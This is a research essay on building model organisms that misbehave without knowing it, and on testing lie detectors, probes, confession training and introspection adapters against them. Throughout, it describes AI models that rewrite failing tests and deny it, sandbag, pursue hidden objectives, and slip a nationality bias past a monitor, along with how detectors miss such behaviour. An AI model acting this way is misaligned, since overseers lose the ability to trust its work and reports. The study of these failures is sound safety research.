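A builder can mean three different things by saying that a test model doesn't know about its behavior:

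- **Assistant-level ignorance:** the default assistant cannot report the behavior, however an interviewer words the question.
- **Persona-wide ignorance:** no character that the network can play is able to report it.
- **Network-wide ignorance:** no reading of the network's weights or activity reveals that the assistant behaves this way.

Each standard is stricter than the one before it. A character can report the behavior only if the network has the information, but the network may have information that no character ever reports. Nobody can try every character or every way of reading a network, so a builder can't prove that a model meets either of the two stricter standards and can only list the attempts that failed.

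Suppose the builder of the coding assistant gets the following results, which are invented.

| Measurement | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| How often the assistant rewrites failing tests | 10% | 40% |
| The assistant's forecast about itself | 5% | 2% |
| Forecast about the assistant by the same network, prompted as an outside engineer | 12% | 36% |
| Probe score for "this assistant rewrites failing tests" (0 is false, 1 is true) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

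The assistant denies the behavior. If it also leaves test files off its review checklist, it meets the assistant-level standard. It fails the persona-wide standard if the engineer's fairly accurate forecast is specific to this assistant rather than one the engineer would give for any coding assistant. The probe suggests that it also fails the network-wide standard.

Making the whole network ignorant of a behavior may be very hard, because the network has to contain whatever produces that behavior. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, including SDF and training that caused emergent misalignment. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only prompt the model, and over 30 times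 better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces.

Internal activity can reveal that a network was trained on edited tests without showing that the network represents the assistant as something that edits tests. Only such a representation would be a self-belief, so a builder testing for network-wide ignorance has to look for it, as the probe in the example tries to do.

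The standard a test model has to meet depends on the method being tested. In interviews, questionnaires and confessions, the assistant answers the questions, so it is enough that the assistant doesn't know how the model behaves. This is also enough for chain-of-thought monitoring if the assistant is doing the reasoning, but Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models treat their reasoning as part of the assistant's behavior or as a separate computation that helps produce it.

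However, the character answering the questions may change during an interview. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found that models can drift away from their assistant persona. Emotional conversations are one cause, according to Marks and colleagues. A builder should therefore check that the assistant's ignorance lasts through long and emotional interviews as well as short questionnaires.

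A test model needs persona-wide ignorance to defeat methods that bring in a voice other than the assistant's. These methods include asking the network to role-play an investigator, having it complete a report about the assistant, and adding a second, honest personality to the model as an auditing tool. Published tests of inverted-persona models, which act harmfully but call themselves aligned, show assistant-level ignorance at most, so these methods may still work on them.

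Testing activation probes, or lie detectors that use a model's internal activity, requires ignorance throughout the network. In the example, a lie detector might flag the assistant's denial because the network represents it as false. The alarm would be useful to an overseer, but the assistant would not be lying, any more than Bob lies about the Olympics. Before running the test, the builder has to decide whether such an alarm counts as a success, because the same result could otherwise count for or against the detector.

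If the just-persona view is right, an auditor should find no better-informed character in a model whose assistant is thoroughly ignorant. The Qwen3 results tend to support this, but they come from one 32-billion-parameter model and concern facts such as enzyme chemistry. A builder can check this with little effort by repeating the interview in the third person, under several other names, on both the trained model and the original.

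## Telling ignorance from concealment and from habit

If an assistant rewrites tests but denies doing so, its builder has to show that the denial is sincere before using the assistant as a self-ignorant test model. Researchers who test lie detectors need the opposite, a model that says something false while believing the truth. Both have to establish what a model believes when its answers alone can't show this.

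### Why a false statement reveals little about belief

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Their scale of deception comes from research on animals. On it, the dog that whines at the door falls between a stick insect, which misleads predators through its shape alone, and a poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. An observer can tell habit from strategy by changing the situation. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

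Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that learned to assess loan applications through reinforcement learning. The model summarized each application, and a second copy made the decision from the summary. Favoring certain nationalities earned reward on the training data, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have learned to write harsher summaries without knowing why. Smith and colleagues expect the second, because the training was so narrow. If they are right, the model would be self-ignorant and could sincerely deny discriminating by nationality.

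A model's false denial may also be part of a role. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model drop that identity, and they think the prompt had changed what it believed. When they gave it roles from an honesty benchmark, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A builder can try the same instruction on a test model. If the denial disappears, it was probably part of a role, but a denial that stays could still be a lie.

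An agent's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than its words, but only if the observer knows what the agent wants. A dog that walks past unattended food probably hasn't noticed it, because dogs want to eat. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and in ordinary conversation it only talks. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in agents, such as coding models, whose actions can contradict what they say.

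### How researchers have checked what lying models believe

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms to see what evidence the builders had given that the models held the beliefs they were hiding.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | None beyond the behavior |
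| Sandbagging games | Do the same, with other trained behaviors as distractions | None beyond the behavior |
| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviors and resist confessing | None beyond the behavior |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word but never say it | The word was absent from the training data, but the hints identify it |
| Secret side constraint | Follow an encoded instruction while denying they can decode it | The decoded instruction was absent from the training data |
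| Soft trigger | Do worse on a reading test when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | The phrases in the test were new to the model |
| Gender secret | Assume the user is a man, or a woman, and deny it | Answers fit the assumed gender in new situations where nobody asks about it |

In the first three families, the builders checked only what the models did. A password-locked model can learn to give weak answers when the password is missing and not know that it is holding back. Taylor and colleagues wrote in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", that is, as deliberately underperforming.

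The next three families offer better evidence, because the models could not simply have memorized the secret or the trigger. But they could still have learned a regular link between inputs and outputs without representing the secret internally. The soft-trigger phrases, for example, came from groups with related meanings, so a habit learned on some of them could easily extend to others.

Cooney and colleagues consider the gender models the strongest open-weight case. They also praise a closed model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Its hidden goal is to do whatever earns high scores from the models that grade its answers, and it pursued that goal even for scoring preferences held out of its training. Still, Cooney and colleagues conclude that none of the open-weight families is verified well enough to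 support confident claims about what a model believes.

Some of these models might therefore already be self-ignorant. A password-locked model that says it always tries its best could be sincerely wrong. But the survey found only a lack of evidence that the models know how they behave, and a builder needs evidence that they don't.

### A model that confesses to things it does not do

Many model organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable even before anyone adds a flaw. When Cooney and colleagues questioned the unmodified model, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives (18%), 3 of 11 about sandbagging (27%), and between 17.5% and 20% of those about four AuditBench behaviors. For example, it said it had a goal it was not supposed to disclose to users.

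They also questioned a version of Llama whose real hidden objective was to exploit the biases of models that score answers. It said that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". It then falsely said that it had a secret objective to take over the world, and falsely denied that anyone had trained it to exploit the biases.

With answers like these, a confession is weak evidence that the model knows about its flaw, and a denial is weak evidence of either lying or sincere belief. The two models that Cooney and colleagues used instead, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, falsely confessed on at most 2.5% of the AuditBench questions. That makes them a better starting point, but it doesn't show that they know themselves well, because an ordinary model has none of these behaviors and would get a perfect score by answering no to every question.

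### Thirteen models that reason about what they hide

To get models with verified beliefs, Cooney and colleagues wrote prompts that described a hidden behavior and told the model to reason about it privately but deny it in its answers. They ran Qwen with each prompt on about 2,000 questions written for that behavior, plus ordinary trivia. Another model made small edits to the transcripts for consistency, and they then fine-tuned Qwen on the transcripts without the prompt. They did this for seven behaviors on both Qwen models and dropped one version that did not lie consistently, leaving 13 models.

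One model, a maths sandbagger, gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but answers normally in other languages. Another invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety.

Their main check was to discard any run in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had also trained the models on that reasoning, so the reasoning, like the answer, could be a conditioned response. They therefore gave the gender models and the sandbaggers new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. These included translations in which the grammar depends on the user's gender, and a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

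The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the assumed gender in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. An earlier open-weight model meant to assume its user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. The sandbagging models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new maths questions. Cooney and colleagues did not expect 100%, because a model can often do these tasks without using the hidden belief.

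The sandbagger had the best score on this check, but later work raised a doubt about it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes to recognize statements that a model believes are false. They compared models' lies about their own hidden goals with honest denials of goals the models did not have. For the sandbagger based on Qwen 3.6, the probes scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest denial only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the other seven models, the figure was at least 81%. A model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity also did worst on the sandbagger.

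They noticed that the sandbagger tends to reason "I am trained to underperform" rather than "I underperform", and suggest that it may not believe it has the goal when simply asked. When they placed an example of its sandbagging earlier in the conversation, the probe's figure rose to 93%.

The example may have reminded the model of something it knew, or the model may have first learned of its behavior from the example. The probe may also have been responding to the text, since it was trained mostly on statements that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. The test therefore can't show what the model believed without the example. Cooney and colleagues warn about this kind of problem and advise against starting a model's answer with words that partly give it away. Similarly, a builder checking for ignorance should not show the assistant its own edits until the other tests are finished.

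### The same denial as a lie and as the truth

Hollinsworth and colleagues also built a model whose denial is a lie in one setting and honest in another. A line in its system prompt identifies the user as either an enterprise or a free customer. The model recommends Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, to enterprise customers, and did so on 158 of 159 questions about computer chips. It never recommended Bird Labs to free customers. In every interrogation they counted, it denied to both types of customer that it had a goal of recommending Bird Labs.

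At a threshold that flagged about 2% of honest answers, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials but only 2% of the free-tier ones. They suggest that the character serving free customers may believe it has no hidden goal. The separation was not perfect, because a free-tier denial still had a 75% chance of scoring higher than another honest answer.

A builder of self-ignorant models would like to show this kind of contrast, but the free-tier version is not yet such a model, because it doesn't misbehave with free-tier users. The builder could ask it what it recommends to enterprise customers. If it sincerely gave the wrong answer, it would be ignorant of how it behaves with them.

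### Why ignorance is harder to prove

As Cooney and colleagues point out, verifying that a test model is lying is circular, because showing that the model believes otherwise is already a form of lie detection. Testers can therefore use only models whose lies some method can expose, and those lies may be easier to catch than the ones that matter most. Keeping the belief out of the text that a detector reads doesn't fully solve this, since a belief that one method can find may also be easier for other methods to find.

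It is harder to prove that a model doesn't know something than to prove that it does. One convincing sign of the belief is enough to show knowledge, but to show ignorance, the builder has to rule out knowledge everywhere the chosen standard of ignorance covers. When a method finds no sign of knowledge, the model may be ignorant, or the method may be too weak.

Suppose each interview has a probability d of exposing a model that is concealing its behavior. If concealment and ignorance start out equally likely, then after n interviews that expose nothing,

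P(concealment) = (1 − d)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − d)ⁿ).

Twenty such interviews lower the probability of concealment from 50% to 11% if d = 10%, but only to 45% if d = 1%. The calculation also assumes the interviews are independent. A model that has learned to withstand one kind of question will probably withstand it every time, so twenty similar interviews may provide little more evidence than one.

To estimate d, the builder can make a matched concealer, a second model that rewrites tests just as often but knows it does so and denies it. Cooney and colleagues' training method could produce one. If an interview exposes the matched concealer but finds nothing in the candidate test model, that is some evidence that the candidate isn't concealing anything. The reasoning is still partly circular, because the builder can only use a concealer whose knowledge someone can demonstrate, and a subtler one might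 pass the same tests.

Another approach is to remove the incentive to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes a statement if it contradicts the statement under pressure but affirms it when they remove the pressure and change as little else as possible. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this with five answers to each question. The paper is about lies on topics the model knows, so it discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. A builder of self-ignorant models would keep those wrong answers.

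This approach works less well for misconduct. A developer can remove an instruction to lie from the prompt, but earlier training may have taught the model never to admit to cheating. Making the question more neutral does not remove that incentive, because it is in the weights.

### What each explanation predicts

A builder can better distinguish concealment, a conditioned response and a false self-belief by using several tests on which they should produce different results. The table gives the expected results for an assistant that rewrites tests and denies it.

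| Test | Concealment | Conditioned response | False self-belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that use the knowledge implicitly | Allows for altered tests when this helps and does not look like an admission | Does about what the original model does | Relies on its tests being unaltered |
| Private reasoning | Mentions the rewriting or the need to hide it | Gives the denial with no reasons, or with stock ones | Uses the false claim as a reason for other decisions |
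| Probes | Represents the denial as false | Has no stable representation either way | Represents the denial as true |
| Choices with stakes | Avoids options that would cost it if it could not rewrite tests | Shows no preference based on its own rewriting | Accepts those options, expecting no cost |

A model that conceals its behavior may also conceal it in the implicit task. The review checklist suggested earlier has this weakness, because a dishonest assistant might leave test files off the list to avoid detection. In a better task, using the knowledge would help the model without revealing that it has the knowledge, as with the French verb endings. For example, the builder could ask the assistant to write a script that checks whether 200 of its old fixes still work. If the assistant expects that it altered some of the tests, it would probably fetch the original versions first.

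A model's private reasoning is most useful when it contains a definite statement. A plan that skips the test files "because I never edit them" is better evidence of a false belief than a plan that doesn't mention them, although a model that knows someone reads its reasoning could write that without believing it. Smith and colleagues point out that relying on private reasoning alone would label a model honest whenever it deceives without saying so in its reasoning.

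Testers need to check probes against denials they have good reason to think are false. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) give an example in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They wanted to know whether models are sincere when they deny being sentient, so they trained three kinds of probe on questions with known answers. Some of the training prompts told the model to always answer yes or always answer no, so that the probes would not just learn to predict the model's next word.

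They then tried the probes on a different kind of denial. Qwen3 32B denies knowing about subjects such as fraud and hacking, though it very likely does. One kind of probe, a logistic regression, indicated that these denials were false, while the other two indicated that they were true. In one of those two, the reading for whether the model considered itself sentient also rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 when the prompt ordered the model to say yes. Kaiser and Enderby therefore relied on the logistic regression, which indicated that the denials of sentience were sincere.

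This check depends on the model knowing that it has the forbidden knowledge. If safety training instead taught it to deny by reflex, the denials would not be lies. The probe had also been trained on similar questions about drugs and violent crime, whose correct answer was always "yes", so it may have learned to predict "yes" whenever a question mentions dangerous knowledge.

A probe can also find correct information in a model that answers wrongly, so a confident false statement doesn't show that the network lacks that information. In one experiment, researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to work out the gender of a blog post's author and commit to an answer. They sampled 16 answers per post and selected 34 that were persuasive but wrong. A probe that read the model's activity just before reasoning began identified the correct gender in 74% of these cases.

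It also does not show that the model believed the correct answer. The researchers trained the probe on the authors' real genders, so the probe may have combined clues from the text in a way the model never did.

When a choice has stakes, an assistant loses something by keeping up a lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a definition of belief that suits such choices. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement was false. If it would act the same way in both cases, its actions are not evidence of what it believes. A builder can apply this by telling the assistant in some runs that it rewrites tests and in others that it does not, then comparing its choices with those it makes when told nothing.

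### One assistant through all four tests

Suppose the coding assistant attempts 100 bugs. It fixes 50 honestly and rewrites the failing test for 40% of the other 50, so 20 more appear fixed. The builder offers it a trade in which it can no longer edit the test files but gets enough extra time to fix x more bugs honestly. If it accepts, 50 + x bugs will appear fixed instead of 70.

An assistant that knows how often it rewrites tests and wants the highest score should accept only if x is more than 20. One that believes it never rewrites them should accept any extra time at all. By varying x, the builder can find the point x* where the assistant starts to accept, and calculate the rewriting rate that its choices imply:

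implied rate = x* / 50.

If it starts to accept at 3 extra fixes, for example, the implied rate is 6%. A concealing assistant could accept the same offer to look honest, but it would lose about 17 passes. The builder should also check that the assistant cares about passing, for instance by offering it more time without asking for anything in return. If it declines, its other choices are weak evidence of its beliefs.

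The builder runs all four tests on the original model, the matched concealer and the candidate, with these invented results.

| Measurement | Original model | Matched concealer | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rewriting rate | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Fetches the original tests before rechecking old fixes | 30% | 76% | 12% |
| Reasoning mentions that it rewrites tests | 0% | 64% | 1% |
| Reasoning relies on the claim that it never does | 3% | 1% | 35% |
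| Probe score for "I rewrite failing tests" (0 is false, 1 is true) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rewriting rate implied by its choices | 8% | 38% | 6% |

The tests expose the concealer, so they can detect concealed knowledge. On three of the four tests, the candidate's results look nothing like the concealer's.

The candidate may have a false belief or just a habit of denial. Its choices can't settle which, because the original model's implied rate was already 8%. The script and the reasoning are more informative. The candidate fetches the original tests less often than the original model does, and it often gives its supposed good conduct as a reason. A habit of answering no to one question would not explain either result.

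To check this, the builder repeats the script task in new conversations. The candidate fetches the originals 78% of the time when told that an audit found it rewrites tests in 40% of cases, 10% when told that the audit found no rewriting, and 12% when told nothing. Because the last two rates are close, the candidate already believes, by the definition based on action, that it doesn't rewrite tests.

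The probe score of 0.6 could reflect either knowledge that the assistant doesn't use or just traces of the training on edited tests. The builder could reasonably offer this model for testing interviews and confessions, but not for testing a detector that reads internal activity.

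## Testing confession training and lie detectors on models that do not know

Builders can use a model that is probably ignorant of its own behavior to test safety methods that involve questioning models, but the right result depends on the method. Self-report fine-tuning and confession training are meant to make a model say what it believes, so a model that sincerely thinks it behaves well should still say so afterward. A lie detector should not flag that statement as a lie. An introspection adapter might report the behavior anyway, because its training doesn't depend on what the model believes.

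So far, researchers appear to have tested confession training and lie detectors only on models that knew about their flaw or on models where nobody had properly checked whether they knew.

### Training a model to say what it believes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to make factual mistakes and then admit them. They generated 385 school-level questions and used each in two conversations, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In each, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations.

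They tested the model on long tasks in which the system prompt gave it a second, secret objective. In one, the model had to arrange travel for a group but book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. The prompt told it to keep this confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked it to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it did not. They scored the answers with

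F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted and precision is the share of its admissions that were true. The score rose from 0 before training to 0.98 after it, and the model falsely admitted to a hidden objective at most 1% of the time.

Every model in this test knew its objective, because the objective was in its prompt. Li and colleagues warn that their method requires a model to be able to put its objective into words, and that a model might learn to pursue an objective from examples without being able to do so.

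One of their experiments gives a more specific reason to expect failure on a model that doesn't know its own behavior. They collected hard exam questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests it believed that answer. In one version of the training data, the assistant called its usual answer false and the correct answer true, and in the other it did the reverse. The accurate version did little to make the model admit hidden objectives, while the version that matched its mistaken beliefs restored much of the method's effect. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report its beliefs, including false ones. A coding assistant that wrongly believes it leaves tests alone should still deny changing them after self-report fine-tuning.

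### Confessions about a finished answer

A confession covers one answer, not how the model behaves in general. In OpenAI's method, the model responds to a system message by listing the instructions and goals its last answer should have met, saying whether the answer met each one, and naming any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior.

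On average, the model broke the instructions without confessing in 4.4% of its answers. This is a share of all answers, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed is higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, it did not confess to 4.4 / 20 = 22% of the misbehavior.

Almost all the misses came when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized its mistake. OpenAI calls such errors typically benign, which is reasonable for a miscounted sentence, but a misaligned model that doesn't know it is misaligned would produce the same kind of miss. These cases are the nearest thing to a test of confessions on models that do not know, although they involve isolated mistakes by an ordinary model rather than a lasting flaw.

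Confession training might reinforce a sincere false denial. Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions to earn more reward because a model that cheated can easily show what it did, but a model that doesn't know it cheated can't do this. The grader can work without an answer key, so it may miss the fault too, in which case it will reward the model for reporting no fault. If the grader catches the fault, the same training could make the model less ignorant by teaching it to look for such faults.

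An assistant that sincerely denies rewriting tests might still find an edited test by rereading its transcript, and then confess to it. It would be less likely to find a flaw that shows up only across many answers, such as a slight bias toward one company.

A model's motives may also be harder to recover than its actions. Barak and colleagues used an improved version of the training on a test in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Many of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay under the limit. Those confessions don't show whether the model was hiding its reason or had no access to it. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

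### A second personality that reviews the answer

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains an honest reviewer into a separate adapter. The adapter is off while the model answers. It then switches on, and the same network reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail.

The test used a Llama 3.3 70B model that favors answers with certain features, such as mentions of countries' populations, because it learned in training that graders reward them. These preferences are invented, so an outsider has no reason to suspect them. Half of the answers in the test showed one of these preferences.

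| Reviewer | Flawed answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The flawed model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The flawed model had very likely learned about its biases, because its training included documents describing them. But it gave contradictory answers when Cooney and colleagues asked about its objective, so it is not a clear example of a model that knows. The 24-point advantage over ordinary Llama also has two possible explanations. The reviewer may have remembered why it wrote the answer, or it may have known the list of biases and recognized one in the answer. In the second case, an outside model trained on the same documents might do as well.

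Dietz and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from such surface cues in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They swapped the system prompts of biased and unbiased answers, so that each answer appeared with instructions that had not produced it. The swap lowered the reviewer's accuracy on Gemma's own answers by 9.2 points. A second reviewer, trained and tested on Qwen's answers, lost 4.5 points. Gemma's reasoning played no part in Qwen's answers, so Dietz and colleagues attribute those 4.5 points to surface cues and the other 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning, though they call the split approximate.

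This method should also fail on a model that doesn't know it is misbehaving. Dietz and colleagues tried to train only on misbehavior that the model was aware of, and they expect training on anything else not to work. Their one clear failure is consistent with this: the reviewers learned to catch many kinds of misconduct that were not in their training data, but were very poor at catching made-up statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. Nobody has tested this, but if they are right, the method failed because the model didn't know the statistics were false.

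The reviewers improved when their training included made-up statistics. A model can therefore learn to report something it may not have known, as long as its trainers supply the answer.

### Introspection adapters learn from the builder's answers

Introspection adapters do this on a large scale. *Introspection Adapters* describes how researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different known behavior, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single shared adapter to make every copy describe its own behavior. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that installs behavior i, and A the shared adapter, training adjusts A to minimize the average of

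−log P(description of behavior i | question, M + Δᵢ + A).

The builders supply the descriptions. Self-report fine-tuning lost most of its effect when the training answers contradicted what the model believed, but this formula does not take the model's beliefs into account. The adapter gets credit for a correct description whether it draws out something the model already knew or infers the behavior from traces in the model's internal activity, so it may report behavior that the model did not know about.

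The researchers think that their adapters mostly draw out knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full adapter, so the information must be easy to reach. But it may not be a self-belief, because a small adapter could also learn to describe traces left by the training on edited tests.

The adapters' results come from four groups of models. Nobody had verified that the 56 *AuditBench* models knew their behaviors. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Another model had been trained on text about invented grader biases. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 behaviors, up from two without the adapter, but it never mentioned the underlying aim of pleasing graders.

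Another nine models answered harmful requests written in code. Given the adapter's output, a summarizing model included the correct behavior among its five guesses 57.8% of the time. Nobody checked whether the nine models knew they behaved this way.

The fourth group comes closest to testing models that do not know. It consists of two models that deliberately underperform on tests, though their builders doubted that the models thought of themselves as doing so. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers mentioned some kind of underperformance, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models that do not underperform.

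One such answer is weak evidence. If 10% of models underperform on purpose, an answer that mentions it raises the probability to

0.10 × 0.330 / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) = 19%.

The reports also did not describe the specific behavior. This version of the adapter had been trained on 28 other underperforming models, so it had learned that underperformance was a likely thing to report.

False reports are a general problem with the method. With the adapter attached, the original model often reported behaviors from the adapter's training set that it did not have. An overseer who mainly wants leads to investigate can tolerate this, and may not care whether the adapter revealed an existing belief or created the report. But if a model denies a behavior and then reports it with an adapter attached, the overseer can't conclude that the denial was a lie.

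### What lie detectors should do with a sincere denial

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. Three do not read the model's reasoning:

- **Apollo probe:** a classifier that reads the model's internal activity during its answer.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a classifier that asks the model whether it just lied, then reads its activity as it says yes or no.
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities of the two answers.

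The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought.

Cooney and colleagues first used prompts to make 31 models lie about trivia, then used their 13 trained models, which know what they are hiding. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.50. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer.

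| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies | Lie scores higher, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's accuracy on trained lies was close to guessing, although it still tended to score lies higher. Cooney and colleagues had set the probe's cut-off using ordinary chat answers, and it was apparently wrong for these models. The judge reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the builders had kept only transcripts whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

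These results are for models that know. A perfect detector should not react to a model that doesn't know, so a lack of reaction is informative only if the same detector reliably catches models that do. Three of these four detectors do not reliably catch them.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The stronger is that detectors will support confident claims about belief, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Even then, the model could have the goal without knowing it. The weaker hope is that detectors will help catch misbehavior by responding to anything that accompanies it. Such a detector might catch a self-ignorant model, but a lie-detection benchmark would count that as a false alarm.

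Sincere false statements can also get into the training data. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples from 12 settings and trained models to say whether they had just lied. For Gemma 3 27B, the probability of scoring a lie above an honest answer rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie that were in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The examples included answers from the models that followed a star without mentioning it. If those models could not tell that the star had influenced them, their answers were labeled as lies even though they held no contrary belief for a detector to find.

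In the same experiments, before any fine-tuning, models were better at judging whether another AI had lied in a transcript than at saying whether they had lied themselves. Judging a transcript requires no self-knowledge, so this approach should lose the least accuracy on a model that doesn't know it misbehaves, as long as the misbehavior is visible in the text.

### Audits that erase the behavior

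Several of these methods change the model's weights, which can remove the flaw the auditor is looking for. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions hidden in encoded text and to deny doing so. It followed them 81% of the time and confessed less than 1% of the time. After self-report fine-tuning, the confession rate rose to 59%, but the model followed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time and also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained none.

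Training on 500 examples of ordinary chat reduced the behavior about as much as the honesty training did, so the reduction was not specific to that training. A second model, which had learned never to say the word "smile", said it in 175 of 200 tests after further training on ordinary chat.

Li and colleagues did not have this problem. Their model completed its secret objectives about as often after the training as before, presumably because the prompt supplied the objective each time. Builders of self-ignorant models can't put the flaw in the prompt, because that would also make the model aware of it.

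Builders could instead let the untouched model do the task and give the transcript to a separately trained copy. When Li and colleagues tried this, detection became slightly less accurate and the copy revealed fewer details of the objective, but the copy still did much better than the original model. Split personality training avoids the problem because its adapter is off during the task. With any method that changes the model itself, builders should measure the behavior again after the audit and count only confessions to things the model still does.

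### How an average can hide the failure

Suppose a method catches 90% of misaligned models that know their flaw and 5% of those that don't. If 30% of misaligned models are unknowing, it catches

0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 5% = 63% + 1.5% = 64.5%.

Developers who had tested the method only on knowing models would expect it to catch 90% of misaligned models. In fact 35.5% escape, and about four in five of those are unknowing models (28.5 of the 35.5 points). Better honesty training would help little, since raising the catch rate on knowing models from 90% to 99% would raise the total only from 64.5% to 70.8%. If just 5% of misaligned models were unknowing, the method would catch about 86%, much closer to the 90% developers expected.

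The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. If a test set includes some unknowing models and nobody has checked which ones they are, a score of 64.5% could come from a method that is mediocre on every model or from one that is excellent on most and nearly useless on the rest. Developers could improve a mediocre method, but for models that do not know, they would need one that doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

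### The test that is still needed

To tell these cases apart, researchers need matched models that misbehave equally often and deny it equally firmly, but differ in whether they know about it. They also need a version without the flaw, to catch methods that make every model confess. The invented figures below show how often each method might report or flag the coding assistant's rewriting of tests.

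| Method | Knows and denies it | Does not know | Never rewrites tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report fine-tuning | 90% | 5% | 1% |
| Introspection adapter | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| Lie detector | 65% | 3% | 2% |

Self-report fine-tuning looks best if researchers test only the first model. But the adapter's detection rate falls much less when the model doesn't know, so the adapter would catch more misaligned models if more than 43% of them didn't know. It would also raise 15 times as many false alarms. The lie detector's 3% would be correct, because the model's denial was sincere.

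Researchers should run each method both in a fresh interview and just after a task in which the assistant edited a test. If confession training exposes the assistant only after the task, the assistant probably found the edit by rereading. After the audit, researchers should switch off any adapter and repeat the tests of belief. If the assistant now fetches the original test files before rechecking its work, it has learned about itself from the audit and is no longer a self-ignorant test model.

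A first attempt could use the 32 matched pairs of models from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. In each pair, only one model describes its preferences accurately. Researchers could test whether self-report fine-tuning leaves the inaccurate descriptions unchanged while an introspection adapter corrects them. The result would apply only loosely to an assistant that cheats, because these models don't deny anything. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run these methods on such pairs.

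## Whether constructed ignorance resembles what reinforcement learning produces

Tests on constructed models are useful only if the results carry over to models that become misaligned by accident. The likeliest source of such accidents is reinforcement learning, which can reward a coding assistant for rewriting tests even though nobody wanted it to. The argument that a constructed model can stand in for a natural one has three premises:

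1. The constructed model misbehaves in the same way as the natural one.
2. It is unaware of this for the same reason.
3. Two models that are alike in these ways will respond alike to a detection method.

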